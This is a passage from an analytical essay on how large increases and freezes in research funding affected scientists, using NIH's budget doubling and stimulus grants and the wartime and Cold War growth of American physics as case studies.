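In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used NIH records of applications from 1980 to 2000 to compare applicants who won grants with those who were refused. Reviewers rate applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff almost equally, so if output jumps at the cutoff, the grant is the likely cause. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* describes this method, regression discontinuity, as a way to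 control for project quality. Jacob and Lefgren found that a standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, added roughly one paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

The payline grants in the heart and lung study were credited with 8.5 papers each over about the same length of time. The samples and periods differ, but the contrast suggests that most papers credited to a grant near the payline would have been written without it. Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that rejected applicants find other money. These were established scientists with publishable work under way, and a university, a foundation or another NIH grant could support them.

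The country may have got more than one paper for its $1.7 million, because a larger budget can have a much greater effect on the whole field than one grant has on one applicant. Suppose Alice narrowly wins an NIH grant and Bob narrowly loses, and Bob then gets a foundation grant that would otherwise have gone to Carol. If Alice and Bob publish equally, comparing them shows no effect from the NIH grant, but the comparison leaves out Carol, who now has no money. An extra NIH grant for Bob would have freed the foundation's money for her.

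Counting the grantees' own papers would miss any effect on patents by private companies, so estimating the larger effect of funding takes a different design. Sampat describes a 2019 study he wrote with Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Li, which used quirks in NIH's funding rules to find research areas that had received windfalls. An additional $10 million led to 2.3 more patents by private companies, and about half of the effect was in diseases outside the funding institute's main area.

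### More grants or bigger grants

A funder with more money can also give more to the people it already supports, but the returns usually diminish. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, compared the grants of 12,720 researchers in Québec with their publications. They assumed that output is proportional to funding raised to a power β, so that doubling a researcher's money multiplies output by 2^β. If β is 1, researchers with twice the money publish twice as many papers, and any lower value means diminishing returns.

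| Field | Extra papers with doubled funding, all researchers | Same, without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 19% | 32% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 25% | 90% |
| Social sciences | 14% | 56% |

The direction of the effect is the same throughout, but its size is very uncertain. In natural sciences and engineering, removing 60 unusual researchers out of 3,142 changes the estimate from sharply diminishing returns to almost constant returns. For highly cited papers in that field, the estimate shows increasing returns (β = 1.22).

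Other studies mostly agree. Mongeon and colleagues cite research on 720 American bioscientists in which a 10% larger laboratory budget was associated with 7.5% more papers. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) found that funding explained at most 28% of the differences in impact between Canadian researchers. They found no point at which impact levelled off, but the grants they studied were far below the $700,000 a year at which Jeremy Berg, then director of an NIH institute, had found that productivity did. None of these studies is an experiment, and funders tend to give more to scientists who were already productive, which would make large grants look more effective than they are.

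At the rate found for the American bioscientists, doubling a laboratory's budget adds about 69% to its papers, so a second million dollars buys about 69% as many papers as the first. NIH could do better by giving the second million to the next applicant on its list, since the stimulus projects produced around 90% as many papers per dollar as regular ones. In a field with no such applicant waiting, bigger grants may be the best use of the money, even if their returns would be poor by the standards of a larger field.

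### Carrying the results to a small field

The stimulus results depend above all on NIH having far more applications than it funded. In 2009 and 2010 it funded only 17.3% of new proposals, so it could have doubled the number of grants and still refused almost two thirds of applicants. A small funder that accepts 60 of 100 applications cannot double its grants, and long before it ran out of applications it would be funding proposals that its reviewers thought poor. The NIH findings would apply to another field only if it had many refused applications nearly as good as the accepted ones, and reviewers able to recognise them.

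It would also need people ready to do the work. The stimulus applicants mostly had laboratories, staff and a university to administer the money, and Park and colleagues found that stimulus projects were somewhat more likely than regular ones to include a scientist who had held an NIH grant before. The $1.73 billion for refused applications was also small for the field, at about 3% of NIH's normal budget over two years, and too little to affect medical researchers' pay much. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety, by contrast, more than doubled in 2025.

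Jacob and Lefgren's result may carry over even less well, though the error would run in the opposite direction. In a field with one dominant funder, a rejected applicant may have no other source of money, so a grant could determine whether the project happens at all. Each grant would then cause more of the work credited to it than an NIH grant does. The value of that extra work depends on what the applicant would have done otherwise. Papers and citations would be a poor measure of it for a project meant to change a law or a company's safety practices.

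Finally, people respond to money once they know about it. NIH also used the stimulus to announce new competitions, including the Challenge Grants, which drew more than 20,000 applications for 892 awards. The new competitions received $2.71 billion, more than NIH gave to the applications it had earlier refused. They also resemble a funding wave more closely, because scientists wrote their proposals knowing about the new money. Park and colleagues excluded them to avoid confounding their comparison.

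## The doubling of the US medical research budget, 1998–2003, and what followed

NIH had gone through a far larger funding increase before the stimulus. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised the agency's yearly budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 66% after allowing for the rising cost of medical research. Senators Arlen Specter, a Republican, and Tom Harkin, a Democrat, led the effort throughout, according to The New Atlantis' *Reforming NIH*. Freeman and Van Reenen recount that the coalition behind it in Congress wanted to double the budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five.

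Medical researchers were used to growing budgets. Bourne (2013), in *The writing on the wall*, puts the growth at about 9% a year from 1970 to 1998, before inflation, and close to 15% a year during the doubling. Growth then fell to 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and stopped in 2006 and 2007. A 2008 forecast put the 2009 budget 13.4% below its 2004 peak in real terms, although stimulus money then eased the shortfall for two years. Elias Zerhouni, the director of NIH at the time, said that even the pessimists had not expected the budget to fall behind inflation.

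According to Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, NIH's budget rose by 66% and then fell by 10.9% by 2007, which left it about 48% larger than in 1998. They therefore exaggerated when they wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that this decline had largely undone the increase. Medical researchers as a group had much more money than in 1998, but many more of them were competing for it.

### Buildings, professors and postdocs

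NIH used the new money to award more grants and larger ones. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compares 2003 with the average for 1995–98 and finds that the number of awards rose by 47% and their average size by 23% after inflation. Applications rose by 43%, so the success rate (the share of applications that win money) stayed at about 30%.

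Universities had strong financial reasons to expand. Federal grants include an additional payment for overheads, and universities could count loan payments on new laboratories as overheads. They also collected overheads on professors' salaries paid from grants, but not on salaries they paid themselves. It was therefore cheap for a university to hire people whose pay depended on winning grants, though these "soft money" posts were risky for the people who held them. Bourne, a pharmacologist whom NIH funded for almost forty years, thought universities would have been crazy to spend their own money on people rather than buildings. He was drawing on experience and did not measure how much construction these incentives caused.

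Permanent jobs also increased, though more slowly than temporary ones. Freeman and Van Reenen report that during the doubling the number of senior life-science faculty grew by 13% and the number of postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary posts, usually in a senior scientist's laboratory) by 18%. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* (Levitt, 2010) cites a 48% rise in medical school faculty with PhDs between 1993 and 2004, followed by a 1% fall over the next two years. Many of those jobs were probably soft-money posts, which depend on grants.

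Most of the imbalance between postdocs and professors arose before the doubling. There were 0.54 postdocs for every tenured life-science professor in 1987 and 0.77 in 1999. Growth of 18% in the number of postdocs and 13% in the number of professors would have raised the ratio only to about 0.80.

A doctorate in the biomedical sciences often takes six years or more, so laboratories that wanted more staff immediately recruited abroad. Foreign-born scientists accounted for much of the increase in postdocs, and about half of them had earned their doctorates outside the United States. Recruiting abroad let the supply of junior researchers grow faster than domestic training would have allowed, but it did not increase the number of senior posts they could move into.

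### Longer waits and more students

Hur and colleagues studied how the doubling affected postdocs, using government surveys of 3,664 of them from 1995, 2001 and 2003. They compared changes among biomedical postdocs with changes among postdocs in other sciences, where NIH money mattered less. After adjusting for age, family circumstances and other differences, they found that biomedical postdocs had spent about six months longer in their current posts than the comparison predicted. The average time in post across the whole sample was 27.5 months. The number of papers each person published did not change significantly.

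| Group | Change in time in current post | Change in papers per person |
|---|---|---|
| US citizens | about 8 months longer | none detected |
| Permanent residents from abroad | none detected | 44% more |
| Temporary visa holders | about 6 months shorter (weak evidence) | none detected |

The extra money may have let people wait longer for a permanent job and let laboratory heads keep staff they had already trained. But the study has only one survey from before the doubling, so it can't show whether the two groups were already diverging. In the unadjusted figures, about a third of the gap arose because postdocs in other sciences were spending less time in their posts. The survey also covers only people with American doctorates, so it leaves out many recruits from abroad.

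Students also responded to the boom. Blume-Kohout and Clack (*Are Graduate Students Rational?*, 2013) examined whether people choosing a biomedical doctorate responded to the job market at the time or anticipated the one they would graduate into. When biomedical pay rose by 1% relative to other careers, enrolment rose by about 3.4% in the same year. Each additional student place that NIH funded brought in about one more student. Enrolment was not detectably related to pay or job growth six years later, when the students would be looking for work.

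The enrolment response of 3.4% measures the increase in new students rather than in the whole workforce, so it shouldn't be read as much stronger than the supply elasticities for inventors, which were well below 1. About 20,000 students started each year in a field that employed about 280,000 people. A 3.4% increase in entrants would add roughly 700 people, or 0.25% of the workforce, and some of them would drop out.

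Blume-Kohout and Clack also found that when the share of students with NIH money rose by 1%, the completion rate six years later for students who started that year was nearly 2% lower. Universities may have admitted weaker candidates to fill the extra places, or some of the extra students may have wanted only a master's degree. The evidence is thin, with eight yearly observations for enrolment and five for completion. Students who failed to foresee the freeze were not necessarily careless, since the director of NIH had not foreseen it either.

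### More applicants for fewer grants

Freeman and Van Reenen reproduce NIH's yearly figures for its standard research grants, the R01 and its equivalents. The totals below combine those figures for first-time and experienced applicants.

| Year | Applicants | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Share of awards to first-time winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 14,042 | 15,919 | 5,143 | 32% | 37% |
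| 1993 | 18,239 | 21,589 | 4,959 | 23% | 26% |
| 1998 | 17,139 | 20,483 | 6,327 | 31% | 24% |
| 2002 | 18,535 | 22,272 | 6,834 | 31% | 24% |
| 2003 | 20,027 | 24,702 | 7,450 | 30% | 23% |
| 2004 | 22,010 | 27,654 | 7,035 | 25% | 22% |
| 2006 | 22,946 | 29,221 | 6,061 | 21% | 23% |

The number of applicants grew by only 8% in the first four years of the doubling. It then rose by 19% between 2002 and 2004, just as the budget stopped growing. A likely reason is that scientists hired by universities early in the boom needed a few years to set up a laboratory and gather results before they could compete for a large grant of their own.

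Freeman and Van Reenen put more weight on a change in how scientists applied for grants. In their model, each scientist wants one grant and may submit up to two proposals. The very best submit only one, because they are almost sure to win. When NIH makes fewer awards, some good scientists lose confidence that one proposal will be enough and submit a second, so the number of applications can rise even as the chance of success falls. NIH's figures fit this account. Winners of new grants had submitted an average of 1.7 proposals per award in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007, and the share who won with their first version fell from 51% to 28%. A rejected first version could delay a project by perhaps a year. The extra proposals also took up the time of the scientists who reviewed them, many of whom were writing proposals themselves.

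Even so, about four fifths of the 18% rise in applications between 2003 and 2006 came from growth in the number of applicants. Luiggi, in *Too Many Applicants, Not Enough Money*, reports that NIH reached a similar conclusion for a longer period, in which the number of applicants rose from 19,000 in 1998 to around 32,000 in 2011. Wahls (2018), in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, counts applicants over five-year periods, which allows for people who reapply after a refusal. About 60,000 people applied in the five years to 2003 and nearly 90,000 in the five years to 2015. The number who won at least one grant stayed at about 27,500, so an applicant's chance of winning one fell from 46% to 31%.

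Awards fell even though the budget hardly did, because each grant commits NIH to several years of payments. *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Diaz, 2012) models how this turns modest budget changes into large swings for researchers. Suppose every grant pays the same amount in each of four years and the budget has been growing by 15% a year. If growth stops, NIH can fund new grants only with the money freed by grants that have just ended, which it awarded when its budget was much smaller. Spending on new grants therefore falls by 34% in one year without any cut to the budget. Larson called the period of growth "euphoria" and the period after it "hangover" (WGBH, *After the NIH Funding Euphoria Comes the Hangover*, 2014).

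A change in how NIH pays for grants probably had a similar effect in 2025. According to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026), spending on research project grants rose by 3% that year, but the number of new and renewed awards fell by 20.5%. One likely cause was that NIH had begun paying for more grants in full at the start. Applications also rose by 12.9%, and the success rate fell to 13.0%.

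### Hypercompetition

In *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014), four senior biologists argued that the resulting competition was so intense that it made science worse, and called it "hypercompetition". With grant success rates in the low teens of percent, they argued, scientists spend their time on proposals instead of experiments, and both applicants and reviewers favour safe projects over original ones. Scientists who need papers in famous journals to get a job may also publish too soon or exaggerate their findings. They suspected that this pressure led to many published results that other laboratories could not reproduce.

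These authors had worked within the system. Two of them, Marc Kirschner and Harold Varmus, had co-written a 1993 editorial arguing for a doubling, and Varmus later ran NIH while its budget grew. However, their account rests on observation and conversation. The growing number of proposals per award supports their complaint about lost time, but they offer no comparable measure of whether researchers took fewer risks or produced less reliable results after 2003.

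They also traced the imbalance between money and scientists to about 1990 and said the end of the doubling made it worse. The success rate in 1993 was already down to 23%, close to its level in 2006. In a note in the UNT Health Science Center's *NIH Nexus* (2019), Mike Lauer of NIH wrote that the number of applicants seemed to have stabilised and that the share of them winning grants had begun to rise in 2015.

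### What was already happening

Grant winners began getting older long before the doubling, though the two are often mentioned together. The average scientist winning a first R01 was 35.2 years old in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Scientists aged 35 or younger received 22% of grants in 1980 and 3% in 2005. The ageing of the scientific workforce explains only part of this change. After adjusting for the ages of people with doctorates, Freeman and Van Reenen found that a young scientist's odds of winning a grant, relative to those of someone aged 45 or over, fell more than tenfold. They do not blame the doubling for this, but they criticise NIH for not using the new money to reverse it.

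First-time winners received 37% of awards in 1980 but only 24% in 1998, and their share hardly changed during the budget's doubling or the freeze that followed. Between 2003 and 2006 the success rate fell by about a third for experienced applicants, from 35.1% to 23.6%, and by slightly less for first-time applicants, from 20.5% to 14.7%. But an established professor who lost a grant might have to dismiss staff, while a postdoc who never won one might never start an independent career.

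Academic prospects had also been worsening for the best postdocs. Levitt traced 417 winners of a competitive NIH fellowship who started between 1992 and 1994 and would have been looking for permanent jobs around the time of the doubling. By 2009, 27% had tenured posts at research universities. An earlier NIH study, which followed only a small sample, found that 46% of their predecessors had such posts within twelve years of the doctorate. Another 30% of Levitt's group had gone into industry, where annual spending on biomedical research rose by about $40 billion between 1994 and 2008, more than twice the increase at NIH. Counting only university posts therefore overstates how many trained researchers could not find suitable work.

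### Did the money produce more research?

Freeman and Van Reenen doubted that the doubling had produced a matching increase in science. They relied partly on *Is the NIH Budget Saturated?*, a 2007 article in *The Scientist* by the biophysicist Frederick Sachs. Sachs observed that the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories had kept growing at the same steady rate after 1999. Freeman and Van Reenen added that biology and medicine did not increase their share of American scientific articles between 1995 and 2005, although those fields' share of the federal basic research budget had grown.

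The number of papers published is a poor test of what the money achieved. A five-year grant awarded in 2003 was still paying for experiments when Sachs wrote. A count also gives a minor result the same weight as a major discovery, and Sachs himself urged NIH to find out whether current research was twice as good as older research. Alberts and colleagues noted that journals were demanding more experiments for each paper, so the same number of papers may have contained more work. Above all, nobody knows how many papers American laboratories would have published without the doubling.

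The findings on postdocs suggest that total output grew. If each postdoc published about as much as before and there were 18% more of them, together they should have published about 18% more papers, which is far less than the 66% increase in real spending. Some of the difference presumably paid for equipment, buildings and larger research teams. Some went into pay. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that biomedical salaries rose relative to those in other careers until the new graduates arrived.

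### The speed or the stop?

Freeman and Van Reenen argue that NIH would have got more from a gradual increase, mainly because adjustment costs would have been lower. They admit that the data are only "consistent with" this conclusion, and the same data would be consistent with several others. Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, calls the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best" and adds that annual budgets put NIH under pressure to distribute money quickly. He attributes part of the trouble to the plateau that followed. He thinks the episode was bad for innovative research, but calls this an instinct because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. His assessment draws on Freeman and Van Reenen's article, so it is not independent evidence.

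The timing suggests that the end of the rapid budget growth was the main cause of the problems that followed. While the budget was growing, the success rate for grant applications held at about 30%, and both jobs and pay improved. The success rate fell five percentage points in the first year after the doubling ended. To keep funding 30% of applications in 2006, NIH would have needed to make about 8,800 awards, 18% more than in 2003. Its budget had grown by an average of 9% a year for almost three decades before the doubling. In the simple model with four-year grants, growth at that rate after 2003 would have paid for about that many awards, even with the small rise in the average grant.

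A sudden cut can also do damage without a preceding boom. *The Aftershock* simulates recent proposals to reduce NIH's budget. In the simulation, the agency loses 40% of its money and gets it back four years later, but the scientific workforce and the amount of basic research stay below their original path even after the money returns. This result is preliminary, and a 40% cut is much harsher than the freeze after 2003.

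The direct evidence that the speed of the increase did harm is weaker, consisting mainly of lower completion rates among students, longer stays in postdoctoral posts and the temporary rise in pay. But a fast increase also makes it more painful if the budget later stops growing, and the same four-year model gives the size of that shock.

| Budget growth before the freeze | Fall in spending on new grants in the first frozen year |
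|---|---|
| 5% a year | 14% |
| 7% a year (doubles in ten years) | 19% |
| 9% a year (NIH's average before 1998) | 23% |
| 15% a year (doubles in five years) | 34% |

Most of the visible harm therefore came from the end of the budget's growth, and the speed of the earlier rise made it worse. As Bourne stresses, universities had come to depend on growth well before 1998, so even a return to the old rate would only have postponed the problem. He called it "delusional" to expect growth of 9% a year again. The goal of doubling the budget may also have contributed, because legislators could turn to other causes once they had met it.

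If the budget had doubled evenly over ten years, NIH would have received roughly $44 billion less between 1999 and 2008 than it did. A gradual increase might have produced more research per dollar but less research in total over that decade. Freeman and Van Reenen's argument is strongest for a funder that can save the difference and spend it later, which an agency with an annual budget normally can't do.

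Agencies also create some of these problems through the way they divide their money. The budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other academic sciences, did not double in these years. NSF raised its average grant from $78,223 in 1997 to $134,595 in 2006 so that scientists would spend less time applying. The number of awards grew by only 13% while proposals rose from 19,935 to 31,514, so the success rate fell from 30% to 21%, much as NIH's did. Scientists ended up writing more proposals for each award, because the larger grants attracted applicants and the lower success rate led people to reapply.

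### Bridge funds and younger researchers

To soften the next slowdown, Freeman and Van Reenen propose adding a "stabilization" payment to every research grant. The university would have to hold this money in reserve and use it to support researchers when budgets levelled off. They also suggest diverting part of the tax relief for company research into a fund for basic science. They concede that it is hard to predict how well either would work.

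A reserve would need to be large. NIH received about $105 billion from 1999 to 2003, assuming the budget grew evenly, and setting aside 3% of that would have raised around $3.1 billion. Restoring NIH's peak purchasing power would have taken about $3.5 billion in 2007 alone. A $3.1 billion fund could keep good laboratories open while their heads reapplied for grants, but it could not support an enlarged field for long.

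Alberts and colleagues wanted Congress to publish a five-year spending plan and update it every year. They also proposed having fewer trainees and more permanent staff scientists, and gradually raising postdocs' pay to the level of those staff, partly to reduce the number of postdocs. Blume-Kohout and Clack estimate that a 1% rise in pay reduces the number of biomedical jobs by about 1.2%. When about 30 scientific leaders discussed the proposals, they agreed on the problems but not on the solutions, according to *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US*. Cutting the number of PhD students was especially controversial.

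Sampat accepts the case for slower, sustained growth but thinks steadier funding would not fix other problems, such as reviewers' caution and their bias against newcomers. He points out that NIH's budget has grown a thousandfold in real terms since the Second World War, while knowledge of how best to spend it has grown very little. He would pair any large increase with experiments on how to spend it, including randomised trials of different ways to review proposals.

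Freeman and Van Reenen's other main remedy is to favour younger researchers when two proposals are equally good. Scientists learn from the projects they work on, and younger ones have more years left to use what they learn. Earlier independence would also make science a more attractive career. Freeman and Van Reenen are less sure of a third argument, that scientists do their most original work when young. The rule helps only when reviewers can tell that two proposals are equally good, which is harder when one applicant has a short record.

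NIH has tried versions of this. In 2006 it trimmed continuing grants by 2.35% and used the savings to support new researchers. First-time awards recovered from 1,384 that year to 1,663 in 2007. According to NIH (2026), it funded 30% of early-career applicants for new R01-type grants and 32% of established ones in 2023, but only 19% and 20% in 2025. The two groups still had nearly equal chances, but the number of early-career winners fell from 1,587 to 1,144.

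## American physics from wartime mobilisation to the job collapse of 1970

American physics went through two funding waves in thirty years. Military money in the Second World War produced working radar and the atomic bomb in about five years. Cold War funding then raised the number of new physics doctorates from about 150 a year to about 1,600. When the money stopped growing, there were about twenty job seekers for each job on a national register. Historians have also studied how the funding changed physics itself, which is hard to see in statistics like those on medical research.

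### How the war effort grew so quickly

Before the war, the American government paid for little outside research except in agriculture. Industry and charitable foundations, chiefly Rockefeller and Carnegie, supported most academic science. In June 1940, Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee for military research, which a year later became part of a new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Its budget rose 23-fold in two years, from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million the year after, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022). By mid-1946 OSRD had spent $536 million, yet its own staff had peaked at only about 1,500.

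OSRD could spend so much with so few people because it paid others to do the research. It signed more than 2,000 contracts, mostly with universities and companies that already had laboratories, staff and administrators. To encourage them to take part, it covered indirect costs and let many of them keep their patents. It chose whoever could deliver good results fastest, so ten states received 90% of the money. Senator Harley Kilgore complained that big companies and a handful of universities were getting too much of it.

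OSRD set up new laboratories inside universities where no existing one was large enough. The MIT Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar, employed more than 4,000 people at its peak. OSRD also placed roughly 100 contracts for research on atomic fission before the Army took over that work in mid-1943 as part of the Manhattan Project. The project eventually cost about $2 billion, nearly four times OSRD's total, but most of this went on building and running factories to make uranium and plutonium. Construction can use up far more money than research without needing many more physicists.

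Professors put their own research aside, and students left their courses, to join the radar and bomb projects. The number of new physics doctorates fell steeply during the war. In effect, the country stopped training physicists so that it could use the ones it had, which is possible for a few years but not for a field that has to keep growing. Even so, Gross and Sampat note in *America, Jump-Started* (2023) that OSRD had to ration research talent more than funding.

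OSRD also had concrete goals and a customer who would use the results. It chose problems together with the armed forces, and it sent staff to field offices to see how its devices worked in combat. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) calls the military an "anchor customer" for the new radar industry, meaning a large, reliable buyer. Pilots and gunners could tell whether a radar set found aircraft, so a researcher didn't have to persuade a committee that the work was promising.

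Some OSRD projects failed, including synthetic penicillin, for which it had high hopes. But OSRD was running dozens of programmes at once and did not depend on any one of them. For this reason, Gross and Sampat (2023), in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects of the World War II model*, argue that OSRD is a better guide than the Manhattan Project to some modern problems. They think its methods suit an acute crisis best, and they warn that much of OSRD's history comes from the people who ran it, who had policies to promote.

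### What the wartime contracts left behind

OSRD spent over $9 billion in 2022 prices and then closed. To find out whether the spending had lasting effects, Gross and Sampat collected OSRD's contracts and 3,137 patented inventions that the wartime programmes had funded. For each cluster, defined as one area of technology in one county, they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD work. The share was 45.5% for communications technology in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the Radiation Laboratory.

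Before 1940, patenting grew no faster in the clusters that later received a lot of OSRD work than in those that received little. It jumped in the heavily funded clusters during the war, fell back afterwards, and pulled ahead again in the 1950s, so anyone judging the programme by local patents in the late 1940s would have thought its effects were over. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD work. In Middlesex County, communications patenting grew almost thirtyfold during the war, returned to its prewar level, and was more than ten times that level by 1965.

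Gross and Sampat found that new firms started up in these places and others moved in, and that this later growth did not depend on further federal research money. Neither the wartime contractors and inventors nor patents that built directly on OSRD's inventions accounted for most of it. Gross and Sampat conclude that the war brought enough researchers and companies together for each cluster to attract more by itself.

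OSRD did not choose places at random, and if it picked those that were about to flourish anyway, the study overstates its effect. Gross and Sampat reply that it chose projects for their immediate military use rather than their commercial promise. The matching trends before 1940 support them, but electronics might have boomed after 1945 even without a war, and OSRD would have gone to places with good electronics researchers. Comparing clusters also can't distinguish new inventions from inventors who moved, since an engineer who left Ohio for Massachusetts would widen the gap between the two states without inventing anything more. However, after the war, American patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded rose relative to foreign patenting, which neither a worldwide boom in electronics nor movement within the United States would explain.

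### The Cold War boom

The armed forces went on paying for physics after 1945. In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) presents figures that the historian Paul Forman collected. Funding for basic physics research in the United States grew 25-fold over the fifteen years from just before the war to the early 1950s. Military agencies supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Both percentages count money from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a nominally civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, as military. Congress created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950, but its budget was small, and the military share still rose.

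The number of physicists grew quickly too. From 1890 to 1941, the yearly number of new physics doctorates doubled every thirteen years. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, as Kaiser reports in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012). Part of this growth was recovery from the war, which had emptied the graduate schools. But the yearly number also rose from about 150 before the war to about 500 in 1951, a little more than threefold in ten years and still twice the old rate of growth.

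The number of physics doctorates awarded each year then levelled off for most of the 1950s before climbing to about 1,600 in 1970, according to Hecht's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts*. The number of universities awarding them rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970. Each university's average also rose during the 1960s, from about six a year to eleven.

A misused statistic helped to start this second climb. In the 1950s Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard, reported that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many graduates a year in engineering and applied science as the United States. He warned at length that the degrees were not comparable and that many Soviet students took correspondence courses. Newspapers and officials repeated the ratio without the warnings. The ratio also included agriculture and health but left out mathematics and the natural sciences.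 Counting the second pair instead of the first shrank the Soviet lead by a factor of ten, and in physics alone the United States was ahead by two to one.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and leading American physicists used the ratio to argue for more training. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, repeated it in radio talks, although his notes show he didn't know where it came from. In 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, at a cost of about $1 billion. The act paid for some 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when American universities awarded only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

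Kaiser compares this to a speculative bubble. A striking claim attracts attention, which attracts money, which makes the claim look more credible. He does not accuse the physicists of dishonesty, since it was their job to lobby for their profession. But although DeWitt's tables were open to anyone, the people best placed to check the number benefited from it.

With so much money available, the AEC sometimes decided what to build by counting physicists. Kaiser (2020) gives two examples in *Cold War Classroom*. In 1948 the agency's scientific advisers said that research required only one new, more powerful particle accelerator, but the AEC built two to protect physicists' morale. A 1951 memo proposed building one accelerator for every five nuclear physicists who were able and eager to use one, because five was the size of an effective team. By this reasoning, having more physicists justified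 building more equipment, regardless of what anyone expected to discover with it.

The profession also became less diverse as it grew. Women earned about 16% of American bachelor's degrees in physics in the 1930s and 4% in the 1950s, and their share of doctorates fell from 4% to 2%. Since total doctorates more than tripled, the number going to women probably rose a little, but almost all the newcomers were men. Government grants for returning veterans and open discrimination each explain part of the fall in women's share. A physics post at the US Naval Academy, advertised in 1953, was open only to white male American citizens.

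### Narrower specialities

Before the war, American departments expected doctoral students to have a good general knowledge of all of physics. Kaiser traces the disappearance of this ideal through the profession's indexes and journals. *Physics Abstracts*, which summarised articles from around the world, printed 4,090 summaries in 1948 and more than 84,000 in 1971. Its subject index had eight main headings in 1930. By 1965 the index divided nuclear physics alone into 35 topics, up from six a decade earlier, and solid-state physics into 38.

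An index is only an indirect measure of specialisation, because a larger literature needs more headings even if everyone reads as widely as before. Subscribers' choices are better evidence. The *Physical Review*, the main American journal, grew from under 5,000 pages in 1951 to over 30,000 in 1974. Members of the American Physical Society voted in 1955 to split it by subject, but the society's council refused because it did not want to divide the profession. The editors began printing two sections in 1963. Two years later they let members subscribe to just one section, and only 45% kept both.

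In 1970 the *Physical Review* became four separate journals. Submissions stopped growing that same year, which eased the pressure for a split, but the journals have stayed separate. Physics would have become more specialised anyway as knowledge accumulated. Samuel Goudsmit, the journal's editor for more than twenty years, called the process natural evolution. The boom made it happen faster than physicists could plan for, and they divided their subject largely according to what a printer could bind and an editorial office could handle.

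### Teaching quantum mechanics to a crowd

Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the atomic scale, predicts only the probabilities of different results. Physicists have argued since the 1920s about what this implies, for example whether a particle has a definite position before anyone measures it. Kaiser (2020), in *Quantum Legacies*, shows that American teachers in the 1930s thought such questions were part of the subject. Robert Oppenheimer taught about two dozen students at Berkeley and spent nearly a fifth of his course on these questions. Students at Caltech kept shared notebooks of what examiners had asked, which included the physical meaning of the theory's central equation.

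These questions had largely vanished from American exams by the mid-1950s. One Caltech student complained in 1953 that the time he had spent on paradoxes was "of no use in the exam". Between 1949 and 1979, American physicists published 33 quantum mechanics textbooks for first-year graduate students, containing 6,261 problems. Only about 10% required any discussion in words, and the rest were calculations.

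Kaiser suspected that crowded classrooms were the cause. Calculations are easier to mark than essays, and a discussion that works with twelve students may fail with sixty. To test this, he went through lecture notes from graduate courses taught in the mid-1950s and worked out how much of each course dealt with interpretation.

| | Courses that stressed concepts | Courses that stressed calculation |
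|---|---|---|
| Average number of students | 12.7 | 39.3 |
| Share of material on interpretation | 12.8% | 2.6% |

Classes three times as large spent about a fifth as much of their time on interpretation. Explanations other than class size fit less well. Physicists had not solved the puzzles, and researchers outside the United States were still studying them. War work had not left all physicists interested only in calculation. Lothar Nordheim had run a division of the Manhattan Project's Oak Ridge laboratory, yet in 1950 he taught a dozen students at Duke University a course full of conceptual problems. Kaiser also found no relation between how a department taught the subject and where its students later found jobs, which counts against the idea that employers had demanded the change.

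Class size and teaching style could still have had a common cause, such as the kind of professor that large departments liked to hire, but two comparisons make this less likely. Enrolments and textbooks in Britain and Canada followed a similar pattern to those in the United States, while western Europe had little crowding and its textbooks kept their long philosophical sections. Then, when American enrolments collapsed, the old questions came back. The number of new graduate students at Stanford fell from 37 in 1969 to 16 in 1972. That year, short-answer and essay questions made up 40% of its main graduate exam, nearly double their share in the previous decade. University life was changing in many other ways in the early 1970s, so the timing alone is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the evidence from classrooms and other countries.

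Crowding affected research as well as teaching. In the early 1950s, the Berkeley physics department dismissed a young theorist whose work it considered perfectly adequate. He studied difficult points in quantum field theory, and the department chair explained that such work did not readily provide thesis topics. With more than 200 graduate students, Berkeley wanted professors who could hand out problems that were neither trivial nor too slow to solve. Stanford introduced an informal seminar on "speculations in physics" in 1972, once there were fewer students to place.

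Kaiser insists that none of this was a "dumbing down". Leading physicists of ten or twenty years earlier could not have solved the problems in later textbooks. Students became much better at calculating but spent less time asking what their calculations meant, without anyone having decided that this was a good exchange.

### Did military money divert physics?

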